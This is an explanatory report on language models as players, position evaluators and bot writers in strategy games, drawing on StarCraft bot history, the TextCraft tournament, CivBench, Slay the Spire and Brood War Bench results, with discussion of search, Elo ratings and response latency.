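# Language models as players, position evaluators and bot writers in complex strategy games

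## How strategy bots work, and three jobs a language model can do in a game

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers test these models on strategy games because games have fixed rules, a definite winner and opponents of known strength. A model can give the orders during a game, judge who is ahead in a position, or write a program beforehand that then plays without it. Researchers usually measure models against heuristic bots, a much older kind of player that follows rules and scoring formulas written by people.

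In a multi-unit strategy game, such as StarCraft or Civilization, each side commands many pieces at once and usually runs an economy. Planet Wars is a simpler example, in which planets produce ships and players can only send them from one planet to another. Chess is not a multi-unit strategy game, because each player moves one piece per turn.

### What the games demand

Most research on heuristic bots concerns StarCraft: Brood War, a science-fiction war game from 1998. A player starts with a base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player spends these on more workers, soldiers, research, or buildings that unlock stronger units. Extra workers bring in more resources later but leave the base weaker now, so timing matters from the first minute.

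Each side can command up to 200 units, and in a fight every one of them may need its own order about whom to shoot or when to step back. A fog of war hides the parts of the map that a side's units cannot see, so players must send scouts and guess at the rest. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues (2013), explains that players do not take turns and the game advances 24 frames a second, which leaves 42 milliseconds before the state changes. Players have to work on several time scales at once, which the survey puts at about three minutes for a strategic decision, about thirty seconds for a tactical one and about one second for controlling a single unit.

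Civilization proceeds in turns. That takes away the clock and keeps the economy, the hidden map and the many units.

### Why search runs out

Chess programs became strong through search. They simulate sequences of future moves and choose the move that leads to the best evaluated outcome. Search needs a forward model, which is code that computes the next state of the game from the current state and both players' orders, and an evaluation function, which turns a state into a number. Ontañón (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*, uses the common convention that positive numbers favour one player and negative numbers the other.

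There can be too many moves to try. If a side has 10 units and each can independently follow any of 5 orders, the side has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations of orders in a single step. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so a chess program reaches that many possibilities only when it looks between four and five moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If the opponent also has 10 such units and moves at the same time, one step has about 95 trillion possible outcomes.

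Real positions restrict the orders somewhat, but not enough to help. In µRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, Ontañón counted the options in a small position with nine units on each side. One player had 1,008,288 joint orders and the other had 1,680,550. For full StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues assumed 50 to 200 units with about ten sensible actions each, which gives between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ joint orders per frame. A game typically lasts about 36,000 frames.

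Programs therefore have to sample. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program picks a promising line of play, continues it with quick and often random moves, evaluates the final position, and adds the result to a running average for each move along the line. After many repetitions, it plays the move with the best record. This works badly when there are more moves than the program has time to try even once. To address this, Ontañón's naïve sampling assumes that the value of a joint order is roughly the sum of the values of the individual units' orders. For 10 units with 5 orders each, the program keeps 50 running averages, one per unit and order, and uses them to build promising combinations. It also records how each complete combination did and returns to the best ones. In µRTS, the method's lead over other sampling methods grew with the number of joint orders. Other researchers reduce the number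 of options before the search, for instance by letting each unit choose only among a few scripts.

### Inside a heuristic bot

Most StarCraft bots use search for only a few parts of the game. UAlbertaBot, from the University of Alberta, is a good example because its code and design are both public. *Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents* (Churchill and Buro, 2012) describes the design, which is modelled on a military chain of command. A game commander collects what the bot knows and makes the large decisions. If it orders an attack, a combat manager picks a squad and sends it, and a third module controls the individual units once the squad nears the enemy. A separate chain of modules handles production. In the 2011 competition, all of this had to run within 55 milliseconds per frame, and a bot that exceeded the limit too often lost the game.

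Such a bot first needs a build order, the sequence in which it constructs buildings and units at the start of the game. Many bots read it from a fixed list. UAlbertaBot instead receives a goal, such as a certain number of soldiers, and searches for a fast sequence of purchases that reaches it. Search suits this problem because spending a few seconds computing does little harm to a plan that covers several minutes, and the planner can spread the work over many frames.

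The bot also has rules for switching between attack and defence. The 2011 version waited until it had a set number of Zealots, a basic close-combat soldier, and then kept sending them at the enemy base without retreating. For 2012, the team added a combat simulator, according to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*. Before and during a battle, the bot plays out the fight in a simplified model. If the model predicts a win, the squad attacks. Otherwise, it retreats.

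Steamhammer, a bot that Jay Scott has developed since 2016, descends from UAlbertaBot and has gained more components over the years. According to *A tiny starter guide to the code* (2019), a map analyser works out which areas units can walk on and which of them connect by ground. Another module records where enemy units were last seen, to compensate for the fog of war. An opponent model stores records of earlier games so that the bot can change its opening against an opponent it has played before. Scott (2025) notes in *Steamhammer’s version history* that version 1.2.1 played worse than its predecessor because its new features introduced bugs.

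The strengths and limits of fixed rules are clearest in unit control. Churchill and Buro compared two scripts with a search that had 5 milliseconds per frame. One script shot at the weakest enemy in range, and the other, "Kiter", fired and then ran out of reach while reloading. They set up eight small battles against the game's built-in AI, fought each 200 times, and counted a draw as half a win. Kiter scored between 0.89 and 0.99 where its soldiers could outrange the enemy, and between 0.08 and 0.14 where running only wasted time. On average, Kiter scored 0.53, the other script 0.29, and search 0.84.

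In the team's own simulator, however, the search scored a perfect 1.00. The gap comes from the forward model, which did not quite match the game. Blizzard, the game's publisher, has never released the source code, so the researchers had to reconstruct details such as the exact frame in which a shot does its damage. How well search works depends on how accurate its simulation is, and for a commercial game someone has to build that simulation first.

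Bots mostly rely on scripts for decisions above the level of single battles. *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, compared seven early bots and found that most, if not all, followed a predefined strategy at the highest level of decision-making.

That approach did well in competition for a long time. AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, has hosted the main StarCraft contest since 2010. In the first year, 26 bots entered and the organisers ran the games by hand on two laptops. From 2011, every entrant had to publish its source code, partly so that newcomers could build on older bots. Overmind, from Berkeley, won in 2010, Skynet in 2011 and 2012, and UAlbertaBot in 2013. SAIDA, which Samsung researchers had coded by hand, won in 2018. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's entry and one from China, both of which used machine learning, came second and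 third. Stardust, which is often used as a benchmark today, won 1,291 of its 1,350 games in the 2021 contest. The contest was still running in 2026.

These bots are strong compared with other bots. In 2018 Churchill told MIT Technology Review that they could beat some amateurs but were not "even close" to professionals, and the organisers of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2024) still considered the best humans stronger. Beating a heuristic bot therefore does not show that a language model plays like a human expert.

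### One evaluation by hand

People have traditionally written evaluation functions themselves, as Campbell and Churchill, in *Machine Learning State Evaluation in Prismata*, point out. The simplest sort is a weighted sum. Take an invented game in which a soldier counts 10 points, a worker 5, and each unit of income per minute 0.1. Blue and Red have the same of everything:

| | Weight | Each side has | Points for each side |
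|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Workers | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Income per minute | 0.1 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | | | 360 |

The evaluation is Blue's total minus Red's, so 360 − 360 = 0, an even game. With these numbers, the formula gives 0 whether each army stands together or Red's army is split into two groups of ten at opposite ends of the map, with Blue's twenty soldiers between them.

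The second position is close to lost for Red. Frederick Lanchester worked out why in 1916, and *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2015) adapted his idea to the game. If all soldiers are equally good and an army of A soldiers fights a smaller army of B to the end, the larger army has (Aⁿ − Bⁿ)^(1/n) survivors. The more numbers help, the higher the exponent n. It is 1 with swords, where each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time, and 2 with guns, where everyone can fire at once.

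With n = 2, Blue has √(400 − 100) ≈ 17.3 soldiers left after fighting the first ten Red soldiers, and √(300 − 100) ≈ 14.1 after fighting the other ten, while Red has none. Stanescu and colleagues found that an exponent of about 1.56 fitted StarCraft battles best on average. With that exponent, Blue finishes with roughly 9.7 soldiers, which is still a decisive win from equal forces. Splitting its army does Red no harm only when n = 1.

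A bot with a forward model and enough time can recover the missing information by searching ahead until the fighting is over and applying the same crude formula to the result. Blue then has 9.7 soldiers against none, so the formula gives it a lead of about 97 points. Alternatively, the programmer can add a term that penalises a scattered army. But dividing an army can be a good plan, for example when part of it raids the enemy's workers while the main force holds the front, and the new term would lower the score of that plan too.

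Positional judgement means weighing such things together to decide, for example, whether Red's groups can join up before Blue arrives, or whether one of them can reach Blue's undefended workers first. An evaluator that learns its weights from data still lacks this judgement if its inputs leave out location. *Steamhammer's machine learning component* (Scott, 2024) describes an evaluator that learned from past games to estimate the bot's chance of winning from unit counts and technology. It takes into account how many Vultures, a fast raiding vehicle, the opponent has, but not whether they are already among the bot's workers. Scott calls it fairly accurate within that limit. A language model that could read a map and recognise the danger would add something that many hand-made formulas lack.

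### Three jobs for a language model

In direct play, the model supplies the orders during the game. A harness, the software around the model, describes the current state to it and passes its replies back to the game. The model must rely on what the harness shows it, name legal orders for many units, and answer before the situation changes. At StarCraft's normal speed, a reply that takes ten seconds arrives 240 frames late. The harness can make this easier by asking only for broad orders, such as "expand" or "attack the northern base", and leaving individual soldiers to scripts, but then whoever wrote the scripts deserves part of the credit for any win.

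In position evaluation, the model estimates which side is better placed but gives no orders. A tester can show it positions from finished games and compare its estimates with the results or with a strong program's estimates. The results are a noisy check, because the side that was better placed may have blundered later.

When the model writes the bot, it finishes its work before the game starts. A coding agent, meaning a language model with tools to edit, compile, run and test code over many steps, can spend hours writing the program. The finished bot plays at full speed and never calls the model. Because the model can't step in during a game, it must anticipate the situations the bot will face. Overmind's human programmers had the same problem. After their win in 2010, they found that early attacks beat their bot easily, and they did not enter it again. An agent can also start from the public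 source code of UAlbertaBot or Steamhammer, but improving an existing bot is a different task from writing one from scratch.

Heuristic bots show that these abilities can exist separately. Steamhammer's evaluator produces reasonable estimates, but the bot uses them only to choose openings for later games, not to make decisions during play. UAlbertaBot in 2011 had no overall estimate of who was winning, yet it came second, winning 79.4% of its games by building quickly and attacking early. So a language model might see that Red's army is split and fail to produce twenty sensible orders in time. It might also give poor orders move by move and still write a good bot, since a program can repeat one well-tested attack thousands of times without error. But working code does not guarantee a strong player. In *CodeClash* (2025), a tournament in which models revise their programs between rounds, the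 best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won no rounds against an expert human's bot.

Self-play learning systems are a third kind of player, alongside heuristic bots and language models. They learn from enormous numbers of games, many against versions of themselves, and don't need hand-written strategy rules or general training on text. One such system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019.

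### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest measure of a player's strength is its win rate, the share of games it wins, but this depends heavily on the opposition. At AIIDE in 2015, UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against every rival and still finished fourth, with a win rate of 80.2%, because other bots beat the weak entrants more reliably.

Luck also affects the results. If a player's true win rate is p, the typical error in the measured rate after n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two equal players, this is 5 percentage points after 100 games and about 16 after 10, so a 7–3 score is weak evidence that one player is better. In 2015 each bot played about 1,890 games, which brings the error below one point, but UAlbertaBot and the third-place bot were still only half a point apart, which Churchill called a statistical tie.

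An Elo rating, a system from chess, tries to take account of the opposition. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected score. For a player with rating R against an opponent with rating Rᵢ,

P = 1/(1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400)).

Equal ratings give each player an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated player 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. BASIL is a site where bots play one another continuously. In October 2026, Steamhammer's rating there was 2929 when it played Zerg, its best race, and 2806 when it let the game pick its race at random (Scott, 2026, *Steamhammer*). The 123-point gap means the Zerg version should win about 67% of games between the two.

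The Elo formula places all players on a single scale, but results in strategy games don't always fit one. In the 2011 competition, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, and UAlbertaBot beat a bot named Aiur in 29 of 30. Those scores put Skynet about 910 Elo points above Aiur, enough to win more than 99% of their games. Skynet won only 11 of 30, because Aiur's style happened to suit that one opponent. Similarly, a model that beats one heuristic bot may just have found that bot's weak spot.

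A bot's rating also depends on how strong its opponents are. Scott reports that Steamhammer's random-race version plays better than the previous release but has a lower rating, because its rivals on BASIL improved rapidly within a few months. "I expect it's due to AI coding," Scott writes of their improvement.

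## Models giving the orders in games that wait for their answer

In turn-based games such as Civilization, a language model is not penalized for answering slowly, so researchers can measure the quality of its decisions separately from their speed. The largest recent study of this kind, *TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), ran a tournament of 900 games among 18 language models in a small text-based war game written for the purpose.

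### A war game in text

TextCraft is a simplified game in the style of StarCraft, played on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each side begins with a command centre, two workers and 200 resources. Workers build an extractor to mine more resources and a barracks to train fighters, and a side wins by destroying every enemy command centre. Like StarCraft, it has a fog of war.

The game advances in ticks. Every tick, each model receives a text description of its side's view: a map drawn in characters, the position and health of each unit, the work going on in each building, the last known positions of enemies, and any earlier orders that failed. Both models reply with a list of orders in JSON, a common text format for structured data. One order from a recorded game sends nine soldiers, listed by identification code, to square (19, 12). Orders stay in force until the unit finishes them or the model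 replaces them, and the program works out routes and damage. The next tick begins only after both replies arrive, so a model can think for longer without losing game time, although this costs more money.

In TextCraft, the model controls its troops directly, without a script in between. In the tournament version, idle units did not fire on their own, so the model had to name a target for each one. The armies are small. In the most successful style of play, the average army was worth about 400 resources by ticks 61 to 80, or fewer than seven of the fighters that style relied on. Models averaged between 1.5 and 4.2 valid orders per tick. TextCraft tests whether a model can run an economy and a small army with incomplete information, a much smaller task than commanding 200 units.

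Most fighting involves three types of infantry. Marauders do 40% extra damage to soldiers, soldiers do 30% extra to strikers, and strikers do 20% extra to marauders. At average damage, a marauder kills a soldier in two hits and can shoot from twice the distance, while a soldier needs five hits to kill a marauder. But a single striker loses to a single marauder, because it needs four hits and the marauder needs three. Strikers are a good counter to marauders only because they are cheaper. Three strikers cost as much as two marauders. Once they are next to the marauders, the three strikers deal about 29 damage per volley against a combined 60 hit points, while the two marauders deal 24 against a combined 105. Strikers can only hit adjacent squares, though, so they have to arrive together and survive the approach.

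### The tournament

The tournament had ten rounds, each pairing models with similar records. Each pair played two games on each of five maps, swapping starting positions for the second. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4 of its 100.

Winners played winners, so win counts are a poor guide to strength in the middle of the table. GPT-5.6 Sol won 49 games and Claude Sonnet 5 won 51, but Sol had played all of the top four, while Sonnet had played only Astra among them. Artiles and colleagues therefore ranked the models by a Bradley–Terry rating, which uses the same curve as Elo but fits all the results at once. Sol is rated 167 points above Sonnet and won nine of their ten games. Astra is rated 279 points above second-placed Claude Fable 5.1, which gives it an expected score of 83% against Fable. Astra won seven of their ten games, a shortfall that chance could easily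 produce in so few games.

The researchers also gave nine of the models a quiz about game positions:

| Rank of 18 | Model | Wins in 100 games | Rating | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 797 | 100% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 82 | 518 | 100% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 76 | 425 | 99% |
| 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 66 | 311 | 100% |
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 116 | 99% |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | −59 | 100% |
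| 13 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | −141 | 96% |
| 14 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41 | −224 | 96% |
| 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | −725 | 97% |

### Reading the position and playing it

The researchers used the quiz to check whether the tournament measured strategy or just the ability to read dense text. It had 200 questions about 40 observations from recorded games. For 106 questions, the text stated the answer, such as the number of soldiers a side had. The other 94 needed one step of reasoning, such as working out which units could hit a given enemy without moving. The researchers kept a question only if an independent check using the text alone gave the same answer as the game's records.

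Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly and won 45 games, while Opus missed two questions and won 76. Misreading the state therefore can't explain why some models win so much more than others. Bugs in the game do not seem to explain it either. Two models reviewed the top three players' 270 games, ran scripted checks on all 900, and found no rule violations.

To win, a player that can read a position must still guess what the fog hides, judge who is ahead (which other studies test separately), choose a plan, and turn the plan into legal orders a hundred times in a row. The quiz tests none of this. Haiku's quiz result is also a little flattering, because Haiku took the quiz with a high reasoning setting and played the tournament with reasoning switched off.

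Artiles and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are "strategic, not perceptual", but Haiku also had a more basic problem, because it couldn't reliably write a valid order even if it understood the position. Of its 100 games, 92 showed a pattern of failed orders and a late army. In nearly all of those 92, Haiku received a message that an order had failed on at least a fifth of the ticks. Its first fighting unit typically appeared at tick 51, when a good opponent was already attacking.

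The pattern comes from an analysis of all 1,800 performances, two per game. The researchers measured each side's economy, production, combat and positioning over time, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into ten profiles. Because the profiles describe whole games, including their endings, win rates as far apart as 2% and 96% are to be expected. Comparing profiles that start out alike is more informative. In two profiles, the army consists mostly of soldiers. Players won 90% of the games in which that army kept growing and 17% of those in which losses offset production. Two other profiles feature an early second extractor. Players with these profiles won 96% of the time if they kept an army in the enemy's half of the map and 11% if they mostly did not. Models with similar plans got very different results, although an army also grows because its owner is already winning.

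Astra won 93 games, most of its wins, by building marauders early and continually pushing them forward. Its four defeats began with the same opening. Fable inflicted three of them with strikers. In one, a marauder came into view at tick 37, and Fable ordered its first striker at tick 38, pulled its soldiers back and had seven strikers by tick 58. Astra's last marauders were dead by tick 75. In another, Astra answered the strikers with soldiers, and Fable switched to marauders to beat the soldiers. Fable also built strikers against this opening in six games that it lost, because it failed to carry out the counter. The fourth defeat came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also used marauders but aimed three at a time at a single target from high ground. By tick 60 it had killed six and lost one.

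### Longer thinking and written notes

Before the tournament, each model played against itself at different reasoning settings, which control how much text it produces before answering. The highest setting tested won for 14 of the 18 models. Three others tied 5–5, which the rules counted as a win for the lower setting, and Haiku did slightly better without reasoning. Each match was only ten games long, so any single result is weak evidence. But if the setting made no difference, the highest one would have at most an even chance of winning each match, and the chance of it winning 14 or more would be less than 2%.

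The researchers left out settings that often hit a cap on output length, so more thinking might still help. But thinking is expensive. Astra's games cost an average of \$6.89 each, against \$1.23 for Gemini 3.7 Flash in fourth place. The benefit also depends on the game waiting for an answer. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, where the clock keeps running, some lower thinking settings did better.

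A scratchpad was much less useful. This was a private note of up to 2,000 characters, which the model could rewrite at any tick and saw again at the next. Each of the 18 models played ten games against a copy of itself that had no scratchpad. The scratchpad side won 61 games, lost 114 and drew 5, too large a gap for chance, so on average the notes did harm. Three models did better with them, each winning seven of ten games, and kept the scratchpad for the tournament. They may just have been lucky, since a player with no advantage wins seven or more games out of ten about 17% of the time, and 17% of 18 models is about three. One possible reason the scratchpad did poorly is that every observation already lists old enemy sightings and units' current orders, which are much of what a player would write down.

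### Advice from earlier games

Notes written by a stronger model between games helped far more. Artiles and colleagues had two weak student models, Haiku and GPT-5.6 Luna, play one game against each of four scripted bots. A teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the records and wrote a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice, which the student received in its prompt for the next four games. They repeated this twelve times. The student model itself did not change, and the teacher rewrote the handbook from scratch each time, using all the games so far.

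Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Sonnet. With the final handbook, it won 11 of 20 against Sonnet and about half its games against Sol, the model that wrote the advice. With its later handbooks, Luna raised its win rate against Sonnet from 15% to between 55% and 75%.

The researchers then checked whether this was simply a strong model giving good advice. They had Sol write a handbook from the rules alone, and using it, Haiku won none of its ten games against Sonnet. With seven handbooks based on games, four from one set of training games and three from fresh sets, Haiku won 35 of 70 games on the same starting conditions, winning between three and seven out of ten with each handbook.

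All seven gave Haiku nearly the same plan, which was to train six to eight workers, start a barracks at around tick 20, then build marauders. The handbook based on the rules covered every part of the game but left the decisions open. It recommended a mixed army and a new command centre "only when rich and secure". The researchers believe that weak models do better with a definite plan than with advice that requires judgement. That is plausible, but the handbooks based on games were tested by experience as well as more specific, and either difference could explain the result. Telling a teacher to pick one plan from the rules and commit to it would show which of the two matters.

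The recipe also worked because of the students' opponents. Sonnet opens with soldiers in almost every game, and marauders beat soldiers. The researchers showed how much the choice of opponent matters by training Luna against one bot at a time and then testing it against eight language models on five maps. Against a bot that builds only soldiers, Luna learned to build marauders, and it went on to win 63 of 80 test games. When it trained against a bot that builds only marauders, it learned to mass strikers. It beat that bot twenty times in a row but won only 23 of 80 test games, because the language models rarely built the armies that strikers are good against.

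Opus was harder to beat. Haiku never won against it at a high reasoning setting, and Luna won two games out of 80. Haiku would open with marauders as instructed, Opus would break up the attack, and Haiku had no effective response. Artiles and colleagues infer that written instructions can give a weak model a strategy but not the ability to adapt it.

Their further results make that conclusion look too strong. The version of Luna that had learned to build little besides marauders won six of its 20 test games against Opus. Opus may have used a lower reasoning setting in those games, since the researchers describe Luna's two earlier wins as the only ones any student took from Opus at the high setting. Even so, the rigid plan did better in those games than the more flexible handbook had. The handbook's instruction to look at the enemy's army and build whatever beats it is also a simple kind of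 adaptation.

### Few games against scripted bots

TextCraft provides little evidence of how language models compare with heuristic bots. No bot took part in its tournament. The four scripted bots (Random, Economy, Rush and Defensive) served as training partners, and only the two students' training records show how language models did against them.

Haiku played two training runs of 48 games each and was given a new handbook after every four games. It won 26 games, lost 10 and drew 12 in one run, and won 32, lost 11 and drew 5 in the other. Against Economy, the bot that builds only marauders, it won two of twelve games in each run. Luna lost its first four games against Economy before its twenty straight wins, and it soon won every game against Rush. Three of the four bots are deterministic, meaning they always react the same way to the same situation, so a plan that beats one of them once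 will usually beat it again.

The weakest of the 18 models thus usually lost to a script that builds a single type of unit, and a model from the lower half of the table learned to beat that script reliably. It is unknown where the bots would rank among the 18 models, or whether Astra would beat them every time. The bots are also much simpler opponents than UAlbertaBot or Steamhammer. The researchers had the bots play 600 games against each other, but used these games to compare styles, and found that between 65% and 100% of each bot's performances lay outside the normal range for language models.

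### Losing track of a long game

Even the best TextCraft players could agree on a bad long-term plan. In a version with two players per side, Astra and Fable played as a team that could exchange messages, against a copy of the same team that could not. The team with messages lost 18 of 24 games. In 15 of them the partners agreed to save up for extra command centres, which cost 400 resources each, more than six marauders. They completed only one across all 24 games, and their armies fell behind while they saved.

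On one map they made this plan in all eight games and lost all eight. The researchers replayed three of those games and changed only the messages. Whenever one partner proposed the expansion, the researchers added an objection to the start of the other's reply. The team won all three replays with only sixteen messages edited. So it had the skill to win, and it had lost because neither partner questioned a plan that used a lot of resources.

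An average TextCraft game ends after about 112 ticks, while a game of Civilization VI can run for more than 300 turns, each with many decisions. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to Civilization VI through 76 software tools that return parts of the game state as text or carry out orders. Another benchmark of the same name, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), uses Civilization V. In TextCraft, the model receives everything its side can see at every tick, but with the Civilization VI tools it has to request this information. If it doesn't call the tool that lists its units, it won't learn that an enemy is standing next to its city.

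*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by one of the developers, describes a game in which the agent had the best trade network on the map, alliances on every border, and a diplomatic victory within reach by the middle of the game. But one of the six ways to win Civilization is culture, which requires a player to attract more tourists from abroad than any rival keeps at home. French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed, and by then the agent could find no peaceful way to stop it. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, though by a route other than culture.

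In another game, the agent played India and built a large lead in science while France spread its religion across the map for 76 turns. The agent had a tool for tracking religion and had standing instructions to use it.

The full study suggests that such lapses are common. Andrews and colleagues ran 23 games in April 2026 against Civilization's built-in computer players. Nineteen used an ordinary map at Prince, the fourth of eight difficulty levels, and four used a map where only conquest counted. The models won three games, all through science on the ordinary map.

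| Model | Games | Wins | Average score at turn 150 | Defeats with a visible warning | Of these, no check in the last 20 turns | Plans carried out within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 394 | 6 | 3 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 416 | 5 | 1 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 320 | 8 | 4 | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | – |

The differences in wins are far too small to rank the models. Each game cost \$31 to \$229 and took two to eight hours, so playing more would have been expensive and slow. The models' behaviour was more consistent than their results. All of them had long instructions that advised checking every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have shown a rival close to winning at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the model did not check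 during that time.

In the other twelve games, the model did check and still lost. Failing to check is therefore at most part of the explanation, and Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checking would have prevented the other eight losses. A warning 20 turns before the end may also come too late. In the French case, the agent probably needed to act many turns earlier, while it was comfortably ahead.

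The models also often failed to do what they had said they would. At each turn they wrote down concrete plans, such as founding a second city or building campuses, the districts that produce science. Andrews and colleagues followed up 142 of these plans, counting partly completed ones as half done. The models completed 58% within ten turns and 63% within twenty, so most of what was unfinished after ten turns was still unfinished after twenty. The models may have dropped some plans for good reason, which the measure doesn't distinguish from forgetting them. But it is hard to see a good reason for dropping "Check victory progress", which one model wrote down and didn't carry out.

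The three models that played several games averaged four to nearly five cities by turn 100, which met the target in their instructions, so early growth was not the main problem.

CivBench is closer than TextCraft to a contest with heuristic bots, because its opponents are programs written by the game's developers. Three wins in 23 games is a poor result, but it would be worse in a duel, since only one player can win a game with several rivals. Andrews and colleagues point out that they did not run a scripted player through the same 76 tools. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the models' difficulty comes from their strategy and how much from having to see the game through separate queries.

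### How quickly the results change

The models in CivBench are also older than those that lead the TextCraft table, and newer models can play much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured this improvement on Slay the Spire, a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower full of monsters. The game has no armies and no human opponent, but early choices can decide a run hours later, and it waits for every move. In October 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reported that the best models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

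Specialised programs remain well ahead of language models at the highest level of play. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that combines search with a neural network trained on 13.8 million games the program played itself. It won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty, although the exact settings may differ from Epoch's. Training took about a month on a desktop computer.

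Language models may also be getting better at learning from their own games, which the TextCraft students could do only with a teacher's help. Epoch AI has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers several times in a row. Scores stayed roughly flat in its early experiments, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten plays. None of the three took part in the TextCraft tournament, where Claude Fable 5.1 came second.

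## Models giving the orders while the clock runs

Unlike TextCraft and Civilization, which don't advance until the model answers, StarCraft keeps running while the model reads a description of the battlefield and writes its orders, so the battlefield has changed by the time the orders are ready.

### How the delay adds up

A 2025 contest at IEEE CoG, a conference on games, uses a game that runs at 20 ticks per second for at most 2,000 ticks, which gives a player 50 milliseconds per decision. Slower players may still enter, but they "act on stale information". A heuristic bot that answers within 50 milliseconds can make 2,000 decisions in a game. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 took about 2.3 seconds per step. At that speed, GPT-4 would make one decision every 46 ticks in the contest, or about 43 in a 2,000-tick game.

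Those decisions would also be out of date. Suppose the harness sends the model the state at tick 0. The reply arrives at tick 46, and the harness then sends the new state. The next reply arrives at tick 92, and until then the units follow orders based on tick 0. The information behind the current orders is therefore between 46 and 92 ticks old. In general, if a model needs time d to answer and handles one request at a time, its units act on information between d and 2d old. Sending new requests before the old ones return lowers the maximum age towards d, but only a faster answer can lower it below d.

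*LLM-PySC2*, a StarCraft II environment for language models, queries all its agents at the same time, so adding agents to control a larger army doesn't increase the delay.

How much a delay hurts depends on the decision. Information that is five seconds old is good enough for deciding whether to build a second base but useless for pulling back a wounded soldier.

### Brood War Bench

In Brood War Bench (September 2026), Swerdlow had agents play StarCraft: Brood War against each other with the clock running. The agents were Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Grok, so each result belongs to a model together with its company's agent software. Several models entered at more than one thinking setting. There were 171 matches and each listed system played 18, which fits 19 systems that each met every other one once. These were the ten best:

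| Rank | System and thinking setting | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Codex Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| 2 | Codex Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| 3 | Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| 4 | Codex Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| 5 | Codex 5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 6 | Codex 5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
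| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| 8 | Codex 5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| 9 | Codex 5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| 10 | Codex 5.6 Terra, extra high | 9–9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

All ten were slow, with the quickest acting about once every 2.3 seconds and the slowest once every 7.5 seconds. Speed alone did not decide matches, since Luna acted three times as often as Sol at its highest setting but won fewer games.

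Swerdlow suggests that some lower thinking settings may have done better because thinking takes time. The table gives little support for this. Astra won more games the more it thought. Sol did slightly worse at its highest setting than at the other two, but by at most two wins in 18, which is about as much as results typically vary by chance. Astra also cost twice as much money per game at the low setting as at the highest, probably because it acted more often and had to reread the state of the game each time.

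The delay was most obvious when an agent faced a surprise. Codex often sent a Probe, a worker of the Protoss race, across the map to attack enemy workers or buildings. One worker is a small threat, but the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds thinking about it and did nothing else. A thirty-second pause lasts 720 frames, during which the agent orders no new workers or soldiers. According to Swerdlow, older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based and lost while they were thinking. Newer ones sometimes did the same but took much more account of the time they spent thinking.

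Codex also had trouble with coordination. It often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army command, and these hardly communicated. The commander had no information about the larger army on its way, so it sent each new unit to attack alone, and the enemy could kill them one by one. In games where Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it was much better at timing attacks and coordinating its subagents. Fable usually tried to build a proper economy and advanced units, and won one game with flying Mutalisks, which require several buildings first. In another game it had the advanced buildings but too small an army, and Opus overran it.

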